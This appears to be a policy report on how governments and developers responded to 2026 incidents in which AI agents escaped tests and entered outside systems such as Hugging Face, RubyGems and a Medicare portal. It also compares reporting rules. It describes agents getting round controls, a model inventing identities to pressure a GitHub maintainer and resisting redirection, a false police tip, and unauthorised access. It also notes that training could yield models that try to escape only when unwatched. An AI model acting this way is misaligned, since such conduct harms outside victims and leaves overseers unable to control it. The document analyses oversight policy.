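| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | Whether the breach infringed fundamental-rights obligations, and whether the Act covers models in testing |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, within five days | OpenAI had signed, the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, and a released model took part |
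| GDPR (EU and UK) | From Hugging Face, if personal data was exposed and people were at risk; doubtful for OpenAI | The duty falls on whoever controls the data |
| NIS2 | From Hugging Face, if the directive covers it | The duty falls on the victim, whoever the attacker is |
| SEC disclosure rule | No | Neither company was listed |
| Computer misuse law (US and UK) | No | These laws punish intruders and contain no duty to report |

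## August to October 2026: what governments did with the powers they had

Almost no rules clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but several authorities could ask questions once it became public. Starting in August, they sent letters, subpoenas and formal requests for information.

### The European Union: four months of questions

On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, a European Commission official said it had yet to decide whether to follow up "more formally" with OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters reports. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response to the breach as silence, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Researchers and campaign groups had written to the Commission urging it to use its new powers early. One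 of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

The European Commission sent the first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. Many of the requests were about copyright and training data. A separate set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring such a request. The requests dealt with safeguards in general, although most of the known break-ins had happened during tests.

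In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Nobody has shown that the agents caused any of the AI Act's four harms, so Soares (2026) goes too far in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* by describing the missing report as one that the Act required. The case against OpenAI is stronger under the Code of Practice, which the company has signed. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI learned of its role when outside researchers published their findings on 11 September, the Code's five-day deadline ended on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article appeared.

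Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. On 7 September The Next Web reported that the Commission had confirmed an incident report from OpenAI, but 11 days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Perhaps OpenAI filed only after the story broke and Euractiv was relying on its own earlier coverage. Outsiders can't easily settle this because incident reports are not public.

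On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the AI Office's scientific advisory panel, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, Punto Informatico reports. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx, which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that each company received two requests and the replies arrived on 24 November.

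On 4 December, more than four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though several accounts, including Fischer and Presta's, call this an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

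The Commission has reasonable grounds for moving slowly. Its AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and no court has tested the Commission's view that the Act covers models that escape from tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that the exemption for testing leaves Europeans "unprotected". If the Commission brought a hasty case and lost, developers could cite the judgment after later escapes.

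These reasons don't explain why the Commission apparently waited until October to ask which European organisations the agents had entered. It could have asked this on 3 August without first settling how far the Act applies to testing. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and a European victim could have been unaware too.

Timing may also complicate any fine. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. The companies' lawyers can argue that the Commission cannot fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission could answer that the companies' risk assessments were still inadequate after that date, which may be one reason for asking how those assessments have changed. A fine for OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident in September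 would avoid this problem, although that incident was less serious.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider threatened with a ban can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. A sales ban would also have little effect on a model that was never for sale. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem, which would suit these incidents better. The AI Office would need access to the model to check the fix, and that access may depend on the US government. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that this could happen again.

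### The United States: who can compel an answer

State attorneys general acted first. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that 15 of them asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face breach. They wrote that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The request was useful because developers may otherwise delete an agent's logs within weeks. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September that referred to "incidents" in the plural.

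California's emergency office had decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach under SB 53. But seven weeks later the state's Attorney General was demanding information about it under his general powers, which don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency can send a company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, or order a group of companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect any of them of a particular offence. If a company refuses, the agency has to go to court. The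 agency would probably find it easier to show that a developer had made false public claims about its safeguards than that an escaped agent was itself an unfair business practice.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, Axios reported. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, and the Senate can ask a court to enforce them, but a senator's letter is only a request. Hawley's position will weaken in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their committees after winning the November elections.

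House Democrats made the request that comes closest to a reporting rule. The party's committee leaders asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. The request is broader than any of the three state laws because it doesn't require that anyone be hurt, and its deadline is shorter than the usual deadline in each. But the Democrats were in the minority and couldn't compel the developers to comply.

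| Step | Legal basis | Can it compel an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | Consumer protection and data privacy law | No, though a company that destroys records after such a letter risks penalties |
| Subpoenas from Alabama and California | Attorneys general's powers to investigate | Yes, with a court's help |
| FTC investigation | FTC Act | Yes, if the agency issues a formal demand |
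| Senate inquiry | Congress's power to investigate | Only with a subpoena |
| House Democrats' 48-hour request | None | No |

Control of the committees will give House Democrats subpoena power, but subpoenas mainly produce records that already exist. A standing duty to report every new incident within 48 hours would need a law, which President Trump could veto. The duty would also need a tighter definition of an incident. Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at frontier developers, far more than congressional staff could read.

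All of these investigations began after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. Officials can get much more detail with a subpoena than from the short statement SB 53 requires, but they need to know about an incident before they can send one. None of these steps would have revealed the January break-in by Claude before Anthropic found it in August.

### Australia: a rebuke and an apology

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke by phone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before he made the Medicare breach public, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and later apologised for the delay.

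Albanese had little law to rely on. Neither Australia's data breach rules nor its reporting rules for critical infrastructure would have required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. The data breach rules require the organisation that holds personal information to report a breach that is likely to cause serious harm. Here that organisation was the government, which said the agent had accessed no personal information. The critical infrastructure rules apply to whoever runs the affected system.

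A public rebuke from a head of government can evidently get a large company to apologize. It works less well as a warning system, because the prime minister first has to hear about the incident, and OpenAI's promise to do better doesn't bind other developers. Four days after Albanese's announcement, Canada learned from the research group Transluce of suspected agent activity on a government website. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, which did not firmly link the activity to its agents.

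### The United Kingdom: a public body with its own incident

In July, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the live internet during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. The institute disclosed this on 4 August and admitted that some agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" directed at real people and organisations, Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*.

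The institute had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. When its first attempts failed, the model turned to a real code repository on GitHub, a platform where programmers share software. It tried to get malicious code past the repository's maintainer and invented several identities to pressure that person. Anthropic published its own review on 23 October, the Associated Press reports. The review found that the model was very hard to divert once the attack had begun, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

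The institute told the public about the incident within five weeks, faster than any developer did in the known incidents before the Hugging Face breach. It had less to lose than a company with customers, but it still had to admit that a government laboratory had let agents bother strangers. Its openness weakens the argument that responsible disclosure of such an incident has to wait for the end of a long investigation.

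The case also shows a gap in the reporting laws. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to report incidents, but the institute's testers were probably the first to see this one. The same was true at Irregular, the contractor that ran the hacking tests in which Claude and Gemini broke into real companies. When the law binds only developers, prompt reporting depends on testers telling them quickly.

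Agents can also cause incidents while a government is testing them. The AI Office has the power to evaluate models, and if it lets agents with hacking skills reach the internet, it could cause the kind of incident it is supposed to supervise. The usual reporting process would not work then, because the office would have to report to itself. The UK institute was in much the same position in July, and dealt with it by publishing.

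### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Fischer and Presta describe the commitment as four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board among them. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

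The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignores it may face embarrassment and the president's anger, but not a fine. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

The best argument for the accord is that it deals with detection, which caused the longest delays in 2026. Internal controls that included regular searches of agents' records might have alerted OpenAI to its agents' activity on RubyGems months earlier. An outside auditor could ask why OpenAI was so slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The accord took effect without a vote in Congress, and it includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. It may also have some indirect legal force, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception if it misleads customers.

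The argument against the accord is that AI companies have made similar promises before. In 2023 several developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to share information about AI risks with governments and one another. Five of the accord's six signatories had made these commitments by September of that year. Three years later, developers still had no shared channel for warning one another about escapes from tests. A company under commercial pressure can also interpret a voluntary commitment loosely or drop it.

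Controls, audits and board committees also keep information mostly inside the company. An auditor may discover that an agent entered a hospital's server, but the hospital will hear of it only if the auditor or the company has a duty to notify it. Under the accord, developers could therefore learn more about their agents while governments learn little more, so it would work better alongside a reporting law than in place of one.

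### What developers changed by themselves

In its most visible response, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios describes this as a pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a much broader halt to the development and testing of advanced models. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of exactly what stopped.

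On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The delay is better evidence of caution than a statement of principle, because anyone can check that the model isn't on sale and the delay presumably cost OpenAI revenue. But a company can still run an unreleased model internally, so delaying a release doesn't prevent break-ins during tests, which is when most of them happened.

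Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay that the whole industry should slow down so safety research could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea, Soares reports. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This could be a real improvement on the six days that METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt spent at OpenAI's offices. Its value depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and go to a regulator without the company's permission.

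Both companies are also disclosing more. The framework that OpenAI published on 16 September is meant to speed up its reporting of misaligned behaviour, according to Euractiv. On 25 September the company revealed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a compromise. Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it.

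No reporting law would have covered the false tip, so voluntary disclosure goes further than SB 53 in this respect. But voluntary disclosure is also slow and selective. Anthropic published the tip 83 days after the event. On the day that OpenAI disclosed its agents' use of US government websites, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the site of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI's account was therefore incomplete, but its review was still under way, so the omission doesn't prove that it was hiding the attempt.

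Outsiders can check an incident most easily when the agents leave traces on somebody else's computers. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, and researchers traced the RubyGems packages because the packages were public. The AI company's part is much harder to verify. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* says that almost everything known about the breach comes from the company responsible for it. That understates the work of Hugging Face and METR, but it is broadly right about OpenAI's safeguards, which METR did not assess.

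The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's promise of stricter monitoring. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may spot a bad plan in a single record, but Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that raising a useful alarm across millions of records is a different task. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and then let the test continue. To find out whether the new monitoring works, an outsider would need to know how many alerts it raises, how many the staff investigate and what they do next. A regulator with the power to demand records could ask for this information.

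## September to December 2026: proposals to widen what must be reported

Officials could investigate the summer's incidents only after someone had made them public. California's governor, two research groups and members of Congress proposed ways for governments to learn of incidents sooner, mainly by requiring developers to report certain events even when nobody has been harmed. The effort in Congress began with a bill in June, before the Hugging Face breach.

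### California's order and LawAI's amendments

Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend changes to existing law. According to LawAI, the order calls for a new definition of "critical safety incident" that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. Only the legislature can put such a definition into SB 53. Its last session ended on 30 November and the next begins on 7 December, so no bill was pending on 4 December. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to sign any bill the legislature passes.

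LawAI has drafted its own amendments. Its first priority is the trigger. A developer would have to report each of these events, whether or not it did any harm:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies the weights of an unreleased model without authorisation.
- A model gets round its developer's controls.
- A model carries out a cyberattack autonomously.
- Critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

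Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to through weapons, autonomous crime, loss of control or automated AI research. One death would be enough to require a report, whereas SB 53's clause on catastrophic risk uses a threshold of more than 50 people.

LawAI chose events that an engineer can observe. A developer can tell from its logs that an agent broke into a server, but it can't be confident whether the agent's behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as SB 53's deception clause requires. The furniture case would probably count as an autonomous cyberattack, but the developer's lawyers might argue that guessing one weak password during a hacking test hardly counts as one. The legislature would therefore do better to list unauthorised access to another party's system instead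 of using the word "cyberattack".

Cal OES could add categories by regulation, as the California Report recommended in 2025. An agency can take years to finish a regulation, as CISA has shown, but the four events would already be in the statute, so a delay would affect only the added categories.

LawAI would also tie the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. SB 53 covers incidents that involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no public data shows whether the internal model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face was above that line. If it was below, OpenAI would have had no duty under SB 53 to report its actions, even if somebody had died. Under the amendment, a frontier developer would report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. The amendment wouldn't cover a company that builds an equally capable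 model with less computing power and never crosses the threshold.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for its clear and limited scope, but warns that a threshold set at a fixed number of operations can stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. It also argues that there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous AI behaviour, and that the law's reports should give legislators the information to refine it. This is a good argument for starting with simple rules, but it works only if developers send some reports, and SB 53's reporting trigger excludes most of the events that legislators would need to study.

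Under the remaining amendments, Cal OES could respond to a report by demanding records and testimony, telling a developer which questions to investigate, bringing in outside experts to examine its systems, and publishing the findings. Developers would have to keep the evidence of an incident for five years. Large developers would also have to send a quarterly report on each category of catastrophic risk, and an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level. At present they summarise whatever assessments they choose to make, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

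Cal OES could send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. If it had learned of Irregular's misconfigured tests in the spring, it could have alerted every company that used the contractor. However, LawAI's list does not require the developer or the state to warn the victim, so the furniture wholesaler might still never learn that an agent had its password.

### What GovAI would add

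In September, the AI policy research group GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Like LawAI, the brief recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It says more than LawAI does about what should happen after an incident.

It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. LawAI would let Cal OES investigate, whereas GovAI would make an outside investigation compulsory above some level of seriousness. METR's work at OpenAI shows why this matters, since METR came by invitation and agreed its questions with the company. Who creates the investigating body also matters. *Congress moves at tech pace*, the LessWrong post about the FRONTIER Act, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to investigate large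 cyberattacks as the transport board investigates crashes, and credits it with a thorough inquiry into a Microsoft email breach. But the board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was still investigating a Chinese intrusion into US phone networks. An AI investigation board created by executive order could be dissolved in the same way.

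GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. RubyGems noticed the flood of packages at once but didn't know for four months whose agents had sent them. If developers had to mark their agents' traffic in a way that outsiders could check, a victim could call the right company on the first day, in effect detecting the incident for it. Marking would work better for agents that go online as part of their ordinary work than for agents that escape, because the traffic of an agent using a stolen credential through an unexpected route may not carry the mark.

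Another recommendation is to specify which data developers must preserve. LawAI's five-year rule applies to evidence of an incident, but developers can't tell which logs are evidence until they notice the incident. Claude's January break-in went unnoticed until August. Requiring developers to keep all logs from hacking tests for a year would have protected those records from routine deletion, but developers would need considerable storage and would have to guard a large collection of sensitive data.

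Finally, GovAI wants developers to submit plans for fixing what went wrong, and somebody to check that they carry them out. In early July, for example, a day after OpenAI's staff restarted the tests, agents got out through another weakness in the service the staff had just repaired. An outside reviewer might also have missed the weakness, but would at least have had a reason to ask whether the service should be connected to the tests at all.

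### The June bill: seven days, and reports on behaviour

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event has occurred. Its text is dated 23 June, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

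Most clauses in the state laws require a report only after a consequence has occurred, but this bill would make some behaviour reportable in itself. A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to tools and systems. It would also have to report stolen weights, credible attempts to steal them, and any model that can seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, even if the model has never done so.

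The bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because a test was built to elicit it, as long as the model isn't in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate that the model would act similarly in public use. In the furniture case, the developer could argue that a hacking test is built to elicit unauthorised access. The Commerce Department would answer that the wholesaler wasn't one of the test's three named targets, which seems the stronger argument.

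The Secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover, and could base the thresholds on capability instead of computing power. This answers Newsom's earlier objection that size is a poor guide to danger. But the reporting duty would not take effect until the Secretary issued a regulation, and CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline is still not in force for the same reason. The Secretary could subpoena records and witnesses to check whether a developer had complied with the reporting duty, and fine it up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

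### The FRONTIER Act and the price of a federal rule

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would displace state AI laws, according to LawAI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. In June the two released a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a mix of frontier safety rules, workforce policy, cybersecurity and standards, with protection for whistleblowers and a three-year limit on state regulation.

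The sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face. They had by then cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin calls an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week exactly the kind of incident that should not "stay behind closed doors".

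The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's reporting trigger with two phrases removed. It drops the condition that a theft of weights or a loss of control must lead to death or injury, which appears in Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, and keeps the clauses on catastrophic risk and deception. A developer would therefore have to report a stolen model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it was stolen, when the police might still be able to find the file.

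The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though its value for autonomous incidents largely depends on what that term covers. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets it to include any model that breaks out of its sandbox, and recommends a definition that would settle the question. Houchin's statement suggests that at least one sponsor interprets the term the same way, but a judge would give more weight to the bill's text than to a press release.

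Under the bill, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have to contain as little as California's reports do, unless the Under Secretary required more by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could not subpoena records about the incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill provides no money for the office and that the Secretary of Commerce would choose its head without a Senate vote.

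The Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. A sandbox escape that triggered a report would rarely justify such an order, because the bill sets the same high threshold of harm for catastrophic risk as SB 53. The Secretary also might not hear of the danger in time, because only licensed outside assessors would have to refer an imminent risk, and only about five companies would be large enough to have to hire one.

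In exchange, the states would lose much of their authority over the subject. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own AI purchases. California's Attorney General relied on general powers for September's subpoena of OpenAI, so he probably could still have served it under the bill.

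The usual case for preemption is less persuasive for incident reporting. Scott Peters, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, argues that companies shouldn't have to comply with fifty sets of rules, but the three state laws already share a definition. SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, even one that doesn't require a report to California, as Counsel Stack's copy of the law shows. A developer could then satisfy the state by reporting to the federal government. Preemption would add a limit on how far a state can go. Congress would widen today's triggers nationwide, but California could no longer adopt the still wider trigger that LawAI proposes.

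In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, which would let states enforce the federal definition even if they disliked it.

The bill would also give Commerce 180 days to set up the channel through which developers report. If the ban on state rules took effect when the president signed the bill, developers might have nobody to report to for half a year. *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies a more lasting risk, which is that the ban could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties, because nothing ties the two together. The June draft would at least have expired after three years.

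Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations of the new rules. The second objection is only partly right. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident through the bill's channel, though the channel isn't meant for other violations. The bill also leaves out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so an employer who found out about a report could fire the employee who sent it.

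The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed it as pending with the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. On 4 December Congress had 30 days left to pass it. If both chambers haven't passed a bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers and could write a reporting bill without Obernolte's preemption clause, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

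### The case against reporting near misses

The FRONTIER Act has no near-miss clause, while Moran's bill and the LawAI and GovAI proposals would all require developers to report near misses. The disagreement is about whether an office could cope with the reports and whether companies would write honest ones. The value of near misses as information is not in dispute, because experience in aviation settled that question decades ago.

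The volume of reports is a worry because Wei and Heim warn that near misses may outnumber harmful events by hundreds to one. An office of ten analysts, each reading ten reports a day for 220 working days, would get through 22,000 reports a year, with no time left to call anyone about them. A report about an agent that found a hospital's password might wait behind several thousand about agents that tried to open a blocked web page.

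Regulators can reduce the volume of reports by sorting them into tiers. A developer could have a few days to report that an agent entered an outsider's system, but give only a quarterly count of attempts that its safeguards blocked. The near-miss clause in Moran's bill makes a similar distinction. It would require a developer to report when serious harm was reasonably likely and was avoided only through luck or something else unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. Under this clause, a developer would not have to report an escape attempt that its sandbox stopped, but it might have to report an agent that got out and happened to find only price lists, provided the alternative was a serious risk to national security or public safety.

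A drawback of tiers is that the developer decides which incidents go in which tier. OpenAI's staff would presumably have assigned the lowest tier to June's alert about agents scanning the company's network, so it would only have been counted in a quarterly total. Moran's clause also leaves out cases where a safeguard only just held, which are worth knowing about.

LawAI's proposal leaves even more to the developer. Beyond a list of observable events, it would require developers to report near misses and other incidents that they themselves consider material to public safety, public health or national security. Developers would not have to guess what a regulator will consider material. But the requirement would be hard to enforce against a company that sincerely considers its own incidents unimportant, and Google did not think it needed to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins because they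 had caused no damage. Regulators would therefore have to rely mostly on the list.

The other objection is that reporting exposes companies to punishment. Within weeks of its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI faced demands from state attorneys general. A competitor that had the same problem but disclosed less would have received none. If companies expect every near miss to start an investigation, their lawyers will cut most of the detail from reports, and engineers may stop writing things down.

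The milder remedy is to keep reports confidential. The FRONTIER Act would restrict them to officials who need to see them, and Moran's bill would exempt them from freedom of information requests and preserve the developer's legal privileges. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and makes it harder for other hackers to copy a technique. It also prevents victims from learning what happened and outsiders from judging whether the regulator acted. The confusion over whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the EU is a small example of this problem.

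Moran's bill would also create a safe harbour for developers that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, in a civil or criminal case, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or penalise that developer. Agencies could still use the information to prevent a danger to the public or to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could still hold the developer liable using facts obtained independently.

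That last exception may not help victims much. Hugging Face had its own records of the July attack, but the wholesaler has almost none, and nearly all the evidence is on the developer's computers. The clause also seems to stop a government from using a developer's reports to justify a stricter rule for that developer, even if they revealed ten escapes from the same kind of test. Officials could respond to the danger of another escape, but lawyers would dispute whether a given measure counted as a response or as regulation.

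Aviation's bargain is much narrower because it covers only prompt reports of inadvertent mistakes. It also protects individual licence holders, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect a large company, which might come to rely on reporting to escape penalties for its own carelessness. The AI version could be similarly narrow, waiving penalties for a prompt first report of a harmless event but not for late reports, repeated failures or incidents with victims.

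As a softer option, LawAI suggests that the EU's AI Office could promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions. The Office could do this through guidance, without amending the AI Act, but it could withdraw the promise just as easily. GovAI suggests running pilots first. A pilot could show whether developers report earlier and in more detail, but with perhaps a dozen developers in the world, it would take a while to tell a real effect from chance.

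It isn't clear that fear of punishment kept companies quiet in 2026. Google and OpenAI gave other reasons for their silence, such as a lack of damage or an unfinished investigation, though a company afraid of being sued would be unlikely to say so. If the stated reasons were the real ones, a clear duty to report and an early deadline would help more than immunity.

*Congress moves at tech pace* raises the less familiar problem that reports of escapes could fall even if models still try to escape. If every escape leads to a report, a developer has a reason to train its models not to try. But training can only penalise the attempts that the developer detects, so it may also produce models that try when nobody is watching. Because reports would fall in either case, a regulator would need to know how thoroughly a company had looked for attempts before treating the fall as reassuring.

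### Four incidents under three triggers

The table applies SB 53 as it stands, LawAI's proposed replacement and the FRONTIER Act to four of the incidents, as if each rule had been in force and covered the models involved. The last column gives California's 15-day deadline, which LawAI doesn't propose to shorten, followed by the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. Both deadlines run from the date when the developer appears to have known enough to trigger them.

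| Incident | SB 53 now | LawAI's trigger for California | FRONTIER Act | Developer knew | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes: agents got round controls and carried out a cyberattack | Probably, as a loss of control | 20 July, or arguably 5 July | 4 August and 23 July; or 20 July and 8 July |
| RubyGems | No: no one hurt | Probably: some packages tried to steal access keys | Doubtful | About 11 September | 26 September and 14 September |
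| Medicare portal | No: no one hurt | Probably: the agent entered a closed system | Doubtful: the agent was doing research online | By 12 August | 27 August and 15 August |
| Gemini | No: no one hurt | Probably: the model entered three companies' systems | Disputable: the tests had an open connection | End of July | Mid-August and early August |

LawAI's trigger does best because it covers what the agent did to others. The FRONTIER Act's trigger depends on the relationship between the developer and its model, which is harder to judge in three of the four cases. OpenAI could argue that the Medicare agent was doing its assigned research and that the company could have stopped it at any time. Google could add that no one had confined Gemini. Moran's older bill may handle these two cases better because it lists attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. However, a developer could argue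 that the clause as a whole concerns attempts to escape human control.

The proposed deadlines would have made the most difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September, two weeks after LawAI's deadline and 26 days after the FRONTIER Act's. However, the reports would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Washington, and neither proposal requires them to tell Australia.

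For Hugging Face, the date the deadline runs from matters more than which rule applies. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI announced its part before either deadline, on 21 July. If the agents' takeover of an internal service on 5 July counted as getting round the developer's controls, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, when the next agents were reaching the internet. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had removed the agents. Widening the trigger without shortening that deadline would therefore have allowed a report that came too late to help Hugging Face.

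No trigger in the table would have produced a RubyGems report in May, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible. The same is true of the break-in by Claude in January. Widening the trigger could even discourage developers from searching their records carefully, because they must report the incidents they find but can truthfully say they have discovered nothing if they don't look.

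LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this by requiring large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify incidents, and by having an outside auditor check every year that they do what they describe. A developer could still comply with only modest procedures.

Regulators would have to decide what "reasonable" means. For hacking tests, it might mean checking for a route to the internet before each run and having a person read the alerts within a day. Neither would take much work, and the first could have prevented several of the spring's break-ins. Searching the records of agents doing ordinary work is much harder. Anthropic's search in July missed the January case, even though that case occurred in a hacking test. A company could run a similar search, satisfy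 a sensible regulator that its procedures were reasonable, and still miss an incident.

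## Why binding rules came after the warnings: the explanations compared

More than four months after OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, Congress had passed no reporting law, and California had not changed the definition that let the breach go unreported. Some of the measures announced since July that look like responses to the breach had already been under way for months or years.

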